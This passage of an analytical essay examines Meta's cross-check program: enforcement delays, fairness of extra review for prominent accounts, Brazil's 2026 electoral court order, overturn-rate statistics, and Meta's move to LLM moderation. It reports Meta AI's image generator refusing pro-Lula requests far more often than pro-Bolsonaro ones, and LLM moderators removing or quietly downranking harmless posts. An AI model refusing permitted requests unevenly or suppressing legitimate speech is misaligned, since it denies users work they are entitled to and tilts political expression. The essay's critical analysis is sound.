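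The delay harmed the people who saw or were targeted by the violating posts, and those in Afghanistan and Syria waited longest. The harm could also continue after Meta deleted a post. As the Board pointed out, people record and reshare posts from accounts with large followings, so copies keep circulating.

The worst documented case involved Neymar, the Brazilian footballer, who had more than 100 million followers. He posted a video containing intimate images of another person on Facebook and Instagram without that person's consent. The Guardian reported that the video was online for more than a day and that, according to an internal Meta review, people viewed it 56 million times before Meta removed it. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog in cross-check.

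Neymar's fame made a quick check extremely valuable, but it gave Meta no reason to leave the video up while it waited for one. The violation was clear, so p, the chance that the video was innocent, was close to zero. If it had been innocent, hiding it for a day would only have made his fans wait. Wrongly leaving it up would have harmed the other person far more, under any plausible weighting of the two harms. The Oversight Board found it difficult to understand how such a post could have failed to reach the front of the queue if Meta was ranking posts by severity. Meta did rank posts, but ranking only determines which post a reviewer opens next. It doesn't stop people from watching a video that is still waiting for review.

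Meta's eventual penalty was also unusually mild. Meta told the Board that it normally disabled accounts for this violation, but had only removed the content in Neymar's case. The size of his audience might justify a careful check, but it cannot justify a milder penalty on the same grounds, because F is the harm of penalising someone who did nothing wrong, and by then Meta knew that he had broken the rule. Disabling the account would have deprived his followers of his future posts, which might count as a loss to them, but if Meta reduced penalties for that reason, its rules would bind people less as they became more popular.

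Decisions have become faster since then. The Oversight Board reported in 2023 that resolution time for most review jobs had fallen by 96%, which would shorten a five-day wait to about five hours. This is only an illustration, because the five-day average predates Meta's baseline period. Meta (2023) reported in November that two steps in its review process could still delay a penalty by up to 24 hours. Staff used those steps to get agreement from colleagues before acting against a listed account, and Meta planned to use them less often. A shortage of reviewers did not cause this part of the delay, so hiring more would not have removed it.

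### Checking a post without leaving it up

A platform can guarantee human review and still act before the review happens. The simplest improvement is faster review. The Oversight Board advised Meta to have reviewers working in the relevant time zones whenever its systems flag a post, to stop running cross-check with a backlog, and not to clear the backlog by having the ranker select fewer posts. Very fast review is possible for a few accounts. In October 2026, Meta told Brazil's electoral court that its safeguards included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. A two-hour limit would not have helped No Kings, whose account was restored in less time than that.

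Software could make second checks even faster. Wallace, citing the Financial Times, noted that by June 2026 large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests. A model can reread a post in seconds, so a platform could use one to decide how to treat the post until a person can review it. This would prevent mistakes only to the extent that the model doesn't make the same errors as the software that flagged the post.

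When a post can't be reviewed immediately, the platform can still limit the harm it does in the meantime. In recommendation 17, the Board advised Meta not to delay all action on posts that might be severe violations. It suggested that, until the review is finished, Meta could show the post to fewer people, hide it behind a notice, or remove it, depending on how much harm the post might do. The Board wanted serious cases hidden or removed at once, whoever had posted them, with a notice in their place explaining that a review was pending.

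Hiding a post is right when it probably breaks the rules or when the harm would be severe, and in the earlier table hiding reduced the expected harm from 81,000 to 9,000. Slowing the post's spread is a compromise. If Meta halves the audience during the check, the expected harm in the same example is 45,000, midway between leaving the post up and hiding it. A platform that knows how often such flags are wrong would therefore do better to choose one or the other. Slowing the spread makes more sense when the platform doesn't know this, or when some viewers would lose more than others by missing the post. For example, Meta could stop recommending a flagged post to strangers but keep showing it to the account's followers, who are the people who need to know if a protest has moved to a different square.

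To choose well, Meta needs an estimate of p, which it could get from its own past reviews. The Board recommended that it use trends in overturn rates to decide how quickly and how firmly to act on different kinds of flag. Meta agreed to study the rates but refused to base new decisions on them. It argued that this could "create an assumption of a violation before the review is conducted", and that it would be inequitable to generalise about a region. The worry about regions is reasonable, because a low overturn rate in some language may mean only that the reviewers understand it poorly. But Meta has to make some assumption about whether a post is innocent when it decides to leave it up or hide it during the check. Its ranker already uses an estimate of the chance that a flag is wrong to choose posts for review, so using a similar estimate to decide what happens to those posts while they wait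 would be a small step.

Meta responded more favourably to recommendation 17 itself, promising in 2023 to implement it fully. It said it already removed some of the very worst posts and reduced the visibility of some potentially harmful ones during review, but it did not say which violations qualified for either treatment. In its November 2023 update, Meta said the work was still in progress and that it was in the early stages of looking for other ways to limit exposure.

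By then Meta had rejected one part of the proposal, the notice that would cover a post during review. Meta objected that the notice would warn the author, who could then delete the post before a reviewer saw it and escape a strike. This is a real drawback, but a limited one, because a violating post stops collecting views as soon as its author deletes it. Meta could also save a copy of the flagged post, finish the review and apply the strike anyway. Meta had also been less concerned about this loophole in the past. In 2021, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by the Oversight Board, users who benefited from cross-check had 24 hours to edit or delete a violating post and avoid any penalty.

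## Is extra review for prominent accounts unequal treatment by status?

The television presenter and the bus driver posted the same photograph with the same caption, and both followed the rules, but cross-check would have guaranteed only the presenter protection against Meta's mistake. This seems to break the principle, usually traced to Aristotle, that like cases deserve like treatment. The caption's words show whether it condemns or praises the slogan, and the presenter's fame is no evidence either way.

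Meta says that the same Community Standards apply to everyone and that it only takes more care over some decisions through cross-check. But unequal care can be unfair too. Suppose a country has one criminal code for everybody but lets only landowners appeal. More innocent tenants than innocent landowners will stay in prison, and the tenants have a good complaint even though the same code applies to both groups.

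The principle allows different treatment where there is a relevant difference, so the objection depends on whether prominence is one. A speaker's identity sometimes helps show whether a post breaks a rule, since a threat from a militia leader is more serious than the same words from a teenager. But a prominent person's identity can count against their post as easily as in its favour. Prominence would also be relevant if software misjudged prominent people unusually often. Meta did list some accounts because it had repeatedly penalised them by mistake, but the same reason applies to an obscure account with that record, and the other categories on the list didn't require one.

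The objection holds even if ordinary users lose very little, as in the invented example with ten checks for 1,000 flagged posts. It is that the platform knowingly protects one innocent person from its errors and not another who is equally innocent.

### Protecting the people who listen

The usual reply is that the extra check protects the presenter's audience, and that the presenter benefits only because she is the one speaking. The Oversight Board accepted a version of this reply. It regarded a list as "a proxy for providing additional protections to critical expression" and did not think a speaker's identity alone justified protection. On this view, Meta lists a war reporter because her next post will probably matter to many people, and because there may be no time to judge its importance after software flags it.

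This explains why the Board accepted follower count as a proxy for public interest but not as the only criterion. A reporter in a war zone, an opposition candidate, a film star and a shoe company could all have two million followers, but the Board thought they posed fundamentally different risks to free expression.

The reply also leaves out some of the people whose speech is affected. The Board warned that rule-breaking posts can discourage the people they target from speaking, and that marginalised groups are likely to feel this most. If a listed politician's abuse of a minority stays up during review, his followers can still hear him, but some members of the minority may stop posting, and nobody can count the posts they would have written.

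### Does an audience strengthen anyone's claim?

The philosopher John Broome's paper *Fairness* (1990) offers a way to test the argument from listeners. Broome distinguishes two kinds of reason for giving someone a good. One is that doing so would produce the most benefit overall. The other is that she has a claim to it, meaning that others owe it to her in particular. In his account, fairness concerns only claims and requires satisfying them in proportion to their strength. Equal claims therefore require equal satisfaction, and a weaker claim still requires some satisfaction when it competes with a stronger one.

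Broome illustrates the difference with a mission that will probably kill whoever goes. One candidate's special talents make her more likely to carry it out well, but no more likely to come back. Her talents are a reason to send her, but her claim to stay behind is as strong as anyone else's. Sending her because of her talents is therefore unfair to her, even if it is the right decision overall.

A large audience is like those talents. Checking the presenter's post does more good than checking the driver's, but that doesn't mean Meta owes her more than it owes him. Broome does not settle which facts create a claim. Plausible candidates are how much a post's author stands to lose and how often the platform has wronged them before, neither of which depends on their number of followers.

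Even if readers have claims of their own, and the presenter has far more readers, none of them has a stronger claim than a reader of the driver's. In the invented example, drawing ten posts by lot gives every flagged post a 1% chance of a check, so every reader has the same chance of keeping a legitimate post. Reserving the checks for famous accounts guarantees a check for flagged posts from those accounts and leaves everyone else's readers with no chance of one. This benefits many more people, which may be a good enough reason to do it, but in Broome's terms it is less fair to readers as well as to authors.

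A reader's claim to see a post can be stronger when the post is more important to her. A voter deciding between two candidates has a stronger claim to hear from them than a fan has to see a singer's holiday photos. Follower counts measure the number of claims but are a poor guide to their strength. The Board's idea of public interest comes closer to measuring strength, which is a good reason for its refusal to rely on follower count alone.

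Broome's account also supports lotteries when several people have equal claims to a good that cannot be divided and there is not enough for everyone. A human check is such a good, since it is useless unless completed. Giving the good to nobody would treat people equally but waste it. A lottery gives it to someone and gives everyone a chance, which Broome regards as a partial substitute for the good itself. If some claims are stronger than others, the chances can differ too.

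A simple lottery would achieve very little at Meta's scale. If Meta spread 5,000 checks at random over 100 million enforcement attempts a day, each attempt would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting one, which is a poor substitute for a check. Broome accepts that a large enough benefit can outweigh unfairness, and the list's benefit to viewers in the invented example may be large enough.

Some lotteries take account of numbers. In *The Individualist Lottery* (2004), the philosopher Jens Timmermann considered a rescuer who can save only one of two groups of different sizes. Everyone gets one ticket, and the rescuer saves the winner's group. If a platform gave one ticket to each expected viewer of a flagged post, the famous posts in the invented example would have 1,000,000 of the 1,099,000 tickets and a 91% chance of getting the first check. The post about the flood shelter would have about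 one chance in 11,000. A platform could also check nine famous posts and draw the tenth by lot from the rest, which would preserve about 90% of the list's benefit to viewers. Both methods give ordinary users some chance, but it is so small that the methods' main merit may be that they exclude nobody in advance.

### Whom Meta actually protected

Even a perfect argument for protecting important speech would justify cross-check only if Meta had listed the people who produce it. The skew towards the United States and Canada (9% of users, 20% of listed accounts, 42% of the posts in list-based review) comes from two separate differences. Relative to its number of users, North America had about two and a half times as many listed accounts as the rest of the world:

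(20 ÷ 9) ÷ (80 ÷ 91) ≈ 2.5.

Each of those accounts also produced nearly three times as many reviews:

(42 ÷ 20) ÷ (58 ÷ 80) ≈ 2.9.

When the two differences are multiplied, North America gets more than seven times as much list-based review per user as the rest of the world. Only the first difference directly reflects whom Meta chose to list. The second could arise because listed North Americans post more, or because Meta's software flags them more often.

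The way accounts got onto the list also favoured some groups. Meta had a dedicated team to make sure that every eligible government official and agency was on it, and their entries had no default expiry date, while most others lapsed after a year unless Meta renewed them. For businesses, media organisations and creators, one criterion was a set amount of spending or revenue across Meta's apps. Meta had no comprehensive system for adding journalists and human rights defenders, and relied on scattered decisions by staff it called "internal experts with high market knowledge". The Board feared that the people most at risk were the least likely to be on the list, because finding them around the world costs money.

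An advertiser that has paid Meta to show an advertisement can fairly expect Meta to show it. But buying that service hardly entitles the advertiser to a guaranteed second review of everything it posts.

When Meta defended the program to the Board, it emphasised people with much stronger claims, such as journalists whose reports from conflict zones mention banned groups and women sharing photographs of breast reconstruction after a mastectomy. The Board agreed that such posts deserve protection, but it had already dealt with several that Meta had wrongly removed. These included the Hyderabad newspaper's report, an Instagram post about breast cancer symptoms, and an Indigenous artist's work against hatred, which several human reviewers had misjudged. Meta recognised each error only after the Board had raised it.

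Meta also argued that it could not always separate its commercial interests from its human rights responsibilities, because giving people a voice is central to both. This is true of a news publisher that also buys advertising, but it does not explain why an account's revenue should count in its favour when its posts have no particular public importance. Meta also applied its own idea of equal treatment inconsistently. It rejected the Board's recommendation to tell listed users directly about rule changes because this would give them "preferential treatment, which is not the goal of the program", yet the program guaranteed them a human check, which is worth far more to a user than an email about a rule change.

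The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, offered a more qualified defence in its comments to the Board. It saw a system based on users as valuable and arguably necessary, because software struggles with context and can misjudge some groups more than others. It thought perfect neutrality was impossible, and that Meta should aim for a balanced list that reflects Facebook's community and should disclose who benefits. It argued that the public would not accept an unbalanced list, however logical the criteria behind it. The institute's *Cross-Checking Cross Check*, which introduces these comments, added that the list had often shielded abusive behaviour by elite users.

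The list that the Board examined was badly balanced by the institute's own test, at least geographically. A better balance would answer an Indian journalist's complaint that American journalists are more likely to be listed, but it would not help the bus driver, because even a perfectly representative list of 660,000 accounts leaves out nearly all of Meta's users.

### Access to exceptions

Listed accounts were also guaranteed access to the Early Response Team, which could make exceptions that ordinary reviewers could not. This advantage would remain even if ordinary reviewers never made a mistake.

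Suppose two people post the same gruesome video of the aftermath of a massacre. An ordinary reviewer removes one copy, correctly applying the rules he is allowed to apply. The other copy comes from a listed account, so it reaches the Early Response Team, which leaves it up as news. Meta has made opposite decisions about identical posts, though nobody misread anything. The removal would probably never be counted as a mistake, because nobody with the power to make the exception saw the post.

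Who is speaking can affect whether a post qualifies for an exception. If a president threatens a neighbouring country, the threat is news because a president made it. That justifies granting the exception to some speakers and refusing it to others, but it doesn't justify considering it only for some. For this reason, the Board said it was misleading for Meta to state that the same policies apply to all users.

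The Early Response Team's wider powers can also work against an author. Some of the rules that require context are prohibitions, such as the one on violent threats against police officers, so the team can remove posts that an ordinary reviewer would have to leave up. The allowances for newsworthiness and for a rule's purpose, however, can only keep posts up. The Board believed that the team also had discretion over account penalties, and Neymar's unusually mild penalty suggests that it did. Meta told the Board that it had no statistically significant data comparing the penalties of listed and unlisted accounts, so it is unclear how typical his case was.

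Meta limited these powers to a small group on the grounds that quality and consistency suffer when more reviewers apply rules that depend on context. This is a serious concern, because if thousands of reviewers judged newsworthiness, two identical posts might get different decisions depending on the reviewer. But that inequality would work somewhat like Broome's lottery, giving every author some chance of a favourable decision. The existing arrangement makes decisions more consistent by denying most authors any chance. Meta's recent plan to train regional language specialists in some of these rules could reduce the difference without giving the powers to every reviewer.

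### Would ordinary users gain if the guarantee ended?

One argument against the list is that it protects the people who could force Meta to improve. Meta would soon fix a classifier that kept removing posts by ministers and film stars. If it spares them while the same classifier keeps removing bus drivers' posts, it receives fewer of the complaints it cannot ignore. The economist Albert Hirschman described a similar pattern in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), arguing that Nigeria's railways stayed bad partly because the customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries.

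The purpose of the list makes this plausible, since Meta graded accounts partly by how far up the company a mistake would be felt. The R Street Institute argued that cross-check let Meta automatically enforce its policies as widely as possible while reversing the removals that would hurt the company, and that this concealed how ambiguous the policies were. The Board said Meta would not need special lists if it moderated everyone's posts more accurately.

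Nobody has measured how much pressure the list removes, and the evidence is mixed. Public anger can produce wider changes. The Board understood that Meta had introduced ranked review, which is open to everyone, partly in response to criticism of the list. But that anger was about the privilege, not about mistakes against prominent accounts. When such a mistake causes an outcry, the company can restore the account, apologise and leave the software much as it was. Ending the list might also send influential people back to their contacts at Meta, whose favours are even harder to audit than a list. The argument is most convincing for errors that affect both famous and ordinary users, because a repair made for one group then helps the other.

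The opposing argument is that taking checks away from prominent users helps nobody unless someone else receives them. Philosophers call it levelling down when people become more equal only because some of them lose. On a normal day, the regional team in the earlier example has 100 reviews for 30 listed posts, which are guaranteed a check, and 150 ranked posts, which have a 47% chance of one. If Meta ends the guarantee and chooses among all 180 posts on the same terms, everyone's chance is 56%. If Meta instead uses the change to cut 30 reviews a day, 70 reviews remain for 180 posts and the chance falls to 39%, which leaves ordinary users worse off than they were under the list.

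Reassigning the time could help a little more than these figures indicate, because at least two reviewers must confirm a listed account's violation and the Early Response Team could consider exceptions for more ordinary posts. But the gain would be tiny compared with the hundreds of thousands of wrongful removals a day. Anyone who wants to end the guarantee for the sake of ordinary users should therefore also ask for a commitment on how the reviewers' time will be used.

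The levelling-down objection is a good reason to keep the check but a poor reason to keep the delay. If Meta hid a listed account's post until it was reviewed, the people whom a violating post would have harmed would benefit immediately, and Meta would not need to reassign any reviewers.

### Equal treatment for two candidates in Brazil

In October 2026 a court ordered Meta to guarantee human review for two prominent users, citing equality. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva faced Senator Flávio Bolsonaro in the second round of Brazil's presidential election, and Lula's coalition complained to the Superior Electoral Court that Meta was favouring his opponent. Among other things, the coalition said Meta had temporarily blocked the campaign's advertising account. Meta replied that the block was an automated error, which it had corrected in just over an hour.

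On October 15, ten days before the vote, Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze ordered Meta to treat the two candidates' content equally or pay 500,000 reais a day. *TSE exige tratamento igualitário a Lula e Flávio nas redes da Meta* (Abrão, 2026) describes the terms. Meta could not disable either campaign's advertising account or block its paid promotion until a person had examined the case. If software imposed a restriction anyway, a person had to review it within two hours. Meta also had to run the promotion that Lula's campaign had bought but that technical failures had blocked. Bellizze refused to order any boost to Lula's unpaid reach because electoral law guarantees equal rules and criteria, not equal results. Two days later, Portal iG's *Eleições* (2026) reported that a majority of the court supported the order.

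Meta answered on October 19, denying that it had favoured anyone. Pontes (2026) reported in *Ao TSE, Meta nega tratamento desigual entre candidaturas presidenciais* that the company cited the two-hour review as one of its measures for equal treatment, although Bellizze had ordered that review four days earlier.

The order makes sense for an election. The candidates are direct rivals, so a mistake against one helps the other, and voters have a strong claim to hear from both. But the order only requires equal treatment between prominent accounts, which is no evidence that Meta treats all users equally. A bakery in Recife might lose its advertising account to the same faulty software on the same evening, and the order would not entitle it to a human check within two hours or at all. Meta could comply perfectly and still treat the two campaigns very differently from millions of other advertisers.

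The dispute also shows how a gap in the software can make a seemingly neutral rule against campaign images block one side far more often than the other. Meta's image generator, Meta AI, refused 98.1% of requests for pictures supporting Lula but only 24.7% of those supporting Flávio Bolsonaro, according to company data cited by Macia (2026) in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens*. Meta told the court that it had since taken steps to make the tool also refuse requests that used the candidates' first names, which suggests that the filter had recognised "Lula" but often missed "Flávio".

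On November 10, after the election, the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais for late and incomplete compliance. The fine was 500,000 reais a day for three days and a million a day for six. Bellizze found no basis for concluding that Meta had deliberately tried to tilt the election, a conclusion that would require robust proof. He also found that Meta had not shown it treated the candidates identically.

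Meta had supplied some of its information in English, as aggregated data or in general statements, which made its account hard to check. Its lawyers told the court there was no proof of unequal treatment. Although it has fined Meta, the court is still investigating whether the company favoured a candidate and has set no deadline for a final ruling, according to JC's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* (2026).

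## Did the extra human checks make decisions more accurate?

The best defence of giving listed accounts better treatment is that it prevented mistakes, which holds only if the extra reviewers were usually right when they disagreed with the first decision. Meta's main evidence was the overturn rate, the share of reviewed posts that the second review found to be within the rules. Meta told the Oversight Board that "overturn rate is the efficacy rate of the cross-check system".

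The overturn rate for list-based review ranged from 30% to 90% within a single year. For ranked review, it was about 80% in February 2022 and about 70% from March to May. We can't tell from these rates whether the reviewers were right, but if they were, Meta had been about to wrongly penalise seven or eight of every ten posts they checked in ranked review.

### What an overturn rate leaves out

An overturn rate is a poor way to judge reviewers because it counts every reversal, including the wrong ones. A reviewer who cleared every post without reading it would score 100%. Meta said it wanted the rate to be high, because a rate of zero would mean it was checking the wrong posts. The rate is a sensible way to judge how Meta chooses posts for review, since checking decisions that are nearly always right wastes reviewers' time.

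Suppose reviewers are right about nine posts in ten, whether or not the post breaks the rules, and they check two batches of 100 flagged posts. In the first batch, only 10 posts are innocent. The reviewers clear nine of those, but they also clear nine of the 90 violating posts, for an overturn rate of 18%. The checks don't reduce the total number of mistakes. Without them, Meta would have wrongly removed 10 posts, and with them it wrongly removes one and wrongly clears nine. In the second batch, 80 posts are innocent. The same reviewers clear 72 of them and two of the 20 violating posts, for an overturn rate of 74%, and mistakes fall from 80 to 10.

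A right reversal removes one mistake and a wrong reversal adds one. If r is the overturn rate and c is the share of reversals that are right, the number of mistakes prevented per reviewed post is

rc − r(1 − c) = r(2c − 1).

A second review improves accuracy only if more than half of its reversals are right. With an overturn rate of 80%, it prevents a net 64 mistakes per 100 posts if 90% of reversals are right, 16 if 60% are, and none if half are.

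Ranked review very probably made decisions more accurate, since its reviewers would have had to wrongly clear 35 to 40 of every 100 posts they saw to cancel the benefit. List-based review is harder to judge because, when its overturn rate was 30%, wrongly clearing 15 of every 100 posts would have cancelled the benefit.

The two rates also can't be used to compare the reviewers, because the two kinds of review received different posts. The ranker's inputs include the chance that a flag is wrong, so its queue should contain many wrongful flags. List-based review takes whatever flagged posts the listed accounts produce. From 2020 Meta ordered most of the cross-check queue by the sensitivity of the account, the severity of the alleged violation and the severity of the penalty, none of which estimates whether the flag is wrong. The overturn rate for listed accounts therefore depended heavily on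 how often Meta's software misjudged them. A faulty classifier could have raised the rate for a month, and a repair could have lowered it again, with no change in the quality of review. The Oversight Board pointed out that the posts Meta protected most did not have a consistently high overturn rate, which by Meta's own standard suggested that it was checking the wrong posts.

Some reversals may not have corrected a mistake. If Meta counted a flag as overturned when the Early Response Team left a post up because it was newsworthy, the overturn rate for listed accounts partly reflected the team's wider powers rather than better judgement.

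The high overturn rate in ranked review is better evidence about the software than about the people checking it. Meta's main public measure of enforcement was prevalence, the share of all views that go to violating posts. A platform can reduce prevalence by removing more posts automatically, and the measure doesn't count the legitimate posts it removes. The Board thought this measure might encourage wrongful removals, and that the consistently high overturn rate supported that suspicion.

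### What Meta did not publish

In its own research, Meta attributed the views that violating posts gained through cross-check to delayed enforcement and "incorrect overturns". But it did not tell the Oversight Board how many overturns were incorrect, or give the Board any evidence that it tracked whether decisions under cross-check were more accurate than ordinary ones.

The Board had asked for that comparison in May 2021, before the program became notorious. When it ruled on the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts, it recommended that Meta report the error rates of cross-check decisions relative to ordinary enforcement. It repeated the request in December 2022. It also wanted separate figures for different kinds of reviewer, because contractors made some of the decisions without the training or access that Meta's employees had. In some languages, Meta relied on non-native speakers who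 used translation software and a tool that highlights slurs. Meta also had no usable data on whether listed accounts received lighter penalties.

Outsiders had limited means of finding the errors themselves. In May and June 2022, an average of 35% of the posts in cross-check could not be appealed to the Board.

Two of the Board's recommendations would have filled most of these gaps. Recommendation 29 asked Meta to publish measures of the harm from delayed enforcement, such as the views that violating posts collect while awaiting review, and to set goals for reducing that harm. Meta refused, saying it already reported prevalence and would not break that figure down further. Recommendation 30 asked for regular reports on cross-check with overturn rates, decision times, and the rates of wrongful removals and wrongful clearances. Meta accepted this in part, promising to work towards an annual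 report but adding that it "cannot commit to which exact metrics will be public". In response to another recommendation, it said it would analyse the accuracy of reviews as well as overturn rates.

The annual report was slow to come: in March 2026, three years after the promise, Meta was still deciding which figures to release.

Meta did keep a related promise to the Board. In 2022 it said that it was building an overall measure of false positives, to balance its prevalence measure, and that it hoped to publish it. In December 2025 it published an estimate that about one removal in ten is wrong. This is progress, but the estimate can't be used to judge cross-check. Meta's published totals imply more than five million removals a day. If cross-check handles about 5,000 posts a day, getting every one wrong would change the overall figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

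### Any reviewer can clear a post

The design of list-based review is another reason to doubt its overturn rates. A post goes to successively higher levels of reviewers, and the process ends when one finds no violation, so Meta can penalise the author only if every reviewer finds one.

Suppose, as before, that reviewers' mistakes are independent and that each reviewer wrongly clears 10% of violating posts, so that four of them clear 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% between them. But suppose that each now wrongly condemns 20% of innocent posts instead of 10%. The chance that all four condemn the same innocent post is

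0.2⁴ = 0.16%.

A majority vote among three reviewers balances the two kinds of mistake more evenly. It wrongly clears a violating post if at least two of the three misjudge it, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. By the same calculation, it wrongly rules against an innocent post 10.4% of the time. The last two columns of the table give the share of wrong decisions for two mixes of violating and innocent flagged posts.

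| Who decides after the flag | Violating posts cleared | Innocent posts penalised | Wrong decisions if 10% of posts are innocent | Wrong decisions if 80% are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (penalty applies) | 0% | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| One reviewer | 10% | 20% | 11% | 18% |
| Ladder of two | 19% | 4% | 17.5% | 7% |
| Ladder of four | 34% | 0.16% | 31% | 7% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 8.9% |

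When most flags are right, the ladder of four makes three times as many mistakes as applying every penalty without a check. It is very accurate when most flags are wrong, but it beats the majority vote only if more than about three-quarters of the flagged posts follow the rules. The majority vote would also need fewer reviews when most flagged posts break the rules, because a violating post usually has to go through most of the ladder's reviews before Meta can act.

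The ladder also inflates the overturn rate. If 10% of posts are innocent, a ladder of four reviews overturns 41% of flags, and three-quarters of those reversals are wrong. Even if every post broke the rules, it would overturn 34%. Meta's lowest reported rate was 30%, so its reviewers must have wrongly cleared fewer violating posts than in this example. One likely reason is that a penalty normally required agreement from only two teams, the regional team and the Early Response Team, with further reviews at Meta's discretion. With two reviews, the overturn rate would be 19% if every post broke the rules. A rate near the bottom of Meta's range could therefore occur even if very few flags were wrong.

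If reviewers share a misunderstanding, as the two Urdu speakers did, the ladder would be less protective and less lenient than the table suggests.

The order of review also affects accuracy. Meta's most specialised staff see a listed account's post only after the regional team has found that it breaks the rules, so the process can automatically correct regional decisions that were too harsh but not those that were too lenient. Meta could fix this with little extra work by also sending the specialised staff a random sample of cleared posts, which would show how many of its overturns were wrong. Its separate system, Dynamic Multi Review, already varies the number of reviews a post needs before a final decision.

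The extra human checks almost certainly made listed accounts that had followed the rules less likely to be wrongly penalised than under ordinary enforcement. But part of that protection came from leniency, which also protected listed accounts that had broken the rules. Reducing both kinds of mistake requires better judgement, and Meta has never published evidence that its cross-check reviewers judged cases more accurately than ordinary enforcement did.

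### Are people still better than the software?

When Meta designed cross-check, it could assume that a person understood a post better than the software that flagged it. Meta now disputes this for much of its ordinary review. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, Meta said that in tests since March 2026 its large language models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. The models are supposed to handle satire and changing slang better than the older classifiers.

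Meta has acted on these results quickly. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the company wanted to raise the models' share of review work from about half in June to 90% by the end of the year. The goal concerns the work, although the headline refers to staff. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) specifies that the goal applies only to certain content formats.

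A relative figure such as "13% fewer errors" is hard to interpret without the original error rate. If human reviewers get 10% of posts wrong, the models get 8.7% wrong. If reviewers get 2% wrong, the models get about 1.7% wrong, a difference of about three posts in a thousand.

The figure also combines missed violations with wrongful removals, unless Meta meant only one of them, so it doesn't show whether wrongful removals rose or fell. Suppose that reviewers judge 1,000 posts, half of which break the rules. They miss 100 of the 500 violations and wrongly remove 100 of the 500 legitimate posts, for a total of 200 errors. A model that catches 10% more violations catches 440 and misses 60. If it makes 13% fewer errors in total, it makes 174, so the other 114 must be wrongful removals. This model fits both of Meta's claims but removes 14% more legitimate posts than the reviewers did. If "errors"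 meant only wrongful removals, their number would instead fall from 100 to 87.

An average can also hide differences between rules. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reported that the company's systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as many violations as people did and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. If the 13% includes that category, the improvement elsewhere must be smaller on average, and in some categories the models could be worse than people. Sexual solicitation tends to follow patterns that software can learn, but the posts that cross-check is supposed to protect are more like a newspaper's post about a Taliban announcement, where the task is to decide whether the newspaper is reporting the announcement or praising it.

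The typical human reviewer in Meta's comparison also may not be a good stand-in for a cross-check reviewer. A regional specialist who can consult policy experts may do much better than a contractor who has seconds to decide. But many users never had access to such a specialist. Meta says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier coverage extended to around 80 languages. For someone whose language has hardly any reviewers, even a mediocre model could be a great improvement because it rereads every flagged post, including those an excellent reviewer would never see.

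A more serious problem is that Meta identifies errors by comparing the models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and according to The Decoder it trains the models on past human decisions. A model trained on many decisions like the two against the Hyderabad newspaper would make the same mistake, and its decisions would be scored as correct if the experienced reviewers shared that misunderstanding. Those reviewers probably do better than that on most posts, but comparing the model with them cannot reveal mistakes that both make.

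The same difficulty could affect Meta's public statistics. In March 2026 Meta announced that it had begun using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content, and that its next reports would reflect this. If similar models enforce the rules and measure the results, violations that both miss will not appear in the figures.

Meta also recently told staff to stop using Google's Gemini for moderation and switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Results for one model are weak evidence about its replacement, so Meta would have to repeat the tests after the switch.

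Some Meta employees doubt that the company is being careful enough. One insider told the Financial Times that the models still removed harmless posts or quietly reduced their visibility, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. This is one person's account and includes no error rates, so it doesn't refute Meta's measurements. But it conflicts with Meta's description of a "phased, careful" transition in which a model takes over only after consistently outperforming the existing system. Meta also has a financial interest in finding the models accurate, since the change could save it billions of dollars a year, although it says its reason is quality.

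Meta has been losing staff who could notice if the models go wrong. In May 2026 it announced 8,000 job cuts, some of them in its safety and integrity teams, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. APC, an international network of civil-society groups, argued that the cuts would most hurt users in the Global South, where moderation was already understaffed and appeals were slow. If the remaining reviewers each have more work, their accuracy may fall, and if it does, the models will look better by comparison without having improved.

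Even if Meta's figures are right, a person can still be useful as a second check on a model. The reviewer only has to be right more than half the time when the two disagree, and doesn't have to be better on all posts. This becomes harder as the model improves. If 90% of its flags are right, a reviewer with the final word must judge more than 90% of the flagged posts correctly to reduce mistakes. That threshold rises to 95% when 95% of flags are right. Guaranteeing a check for every flagged post from a listed account will therefore improve accuracy less and less, unless people concentrate on the posts where the model's decision is doubtful.

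Human reviewers make many of their mistakes separately, whereas a software fault, such as Meta's bug in late 2025, can repeat the same mistake thousands of times within minutes. Average accuracy figures don't capture this advantage of human review. A person who checks even a few of the affected posts may notice the wider problem. To catch such faults, Meta would do better to check a random sample of all removals than only posts from famous accounts, which may not be affected.

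If the models are more accurate than human reviewers, a guaranteed human check will benefit listed accounts less. Those accounts would still get a delay before any penalty and access to reviewers who can make exceptions, but neither advantage depends on people judging posts better than machines do.

### A trial that could settle the matter

Meta could test whether the extra checks improve accuracy by taking a random sample of flagged posts from listed and unlisted accounts. The same posts would be judged separately by an ordinary reviewer, the full series of cross-check reviews, a majority vote of three reviewers, and a language model. Meta would act only on the decision from its normal procedure and record the others, so the test would put no user at additional risk.

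A panel would then decide the right answer for each post. Its members would need to speak the language, know all of Meta's rules and exceptions, and have enough time to look up the context, and some should come from outside the company. Panel members should not see what anyone else had decided. They should judge posts that reviewers had cleared as well as those found in violation, because an overturn rate can't show how many posts were wrongly cleared. If the panel disagreed about a post, Meta should report the disagreement and not count either answer as an error.

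The trial could also test whether knowing an account's status changes reviewers' decisions. Reviewers sometimes need to know who posted something, but not whether the account is on Meta's list, so Meta could show the listing to a random half of reviewers and hide it from the rest. If those who saw it cleared more violating posts, deference to listed accounts would be making decisions less accurate, in addition to any effect of the ladder.

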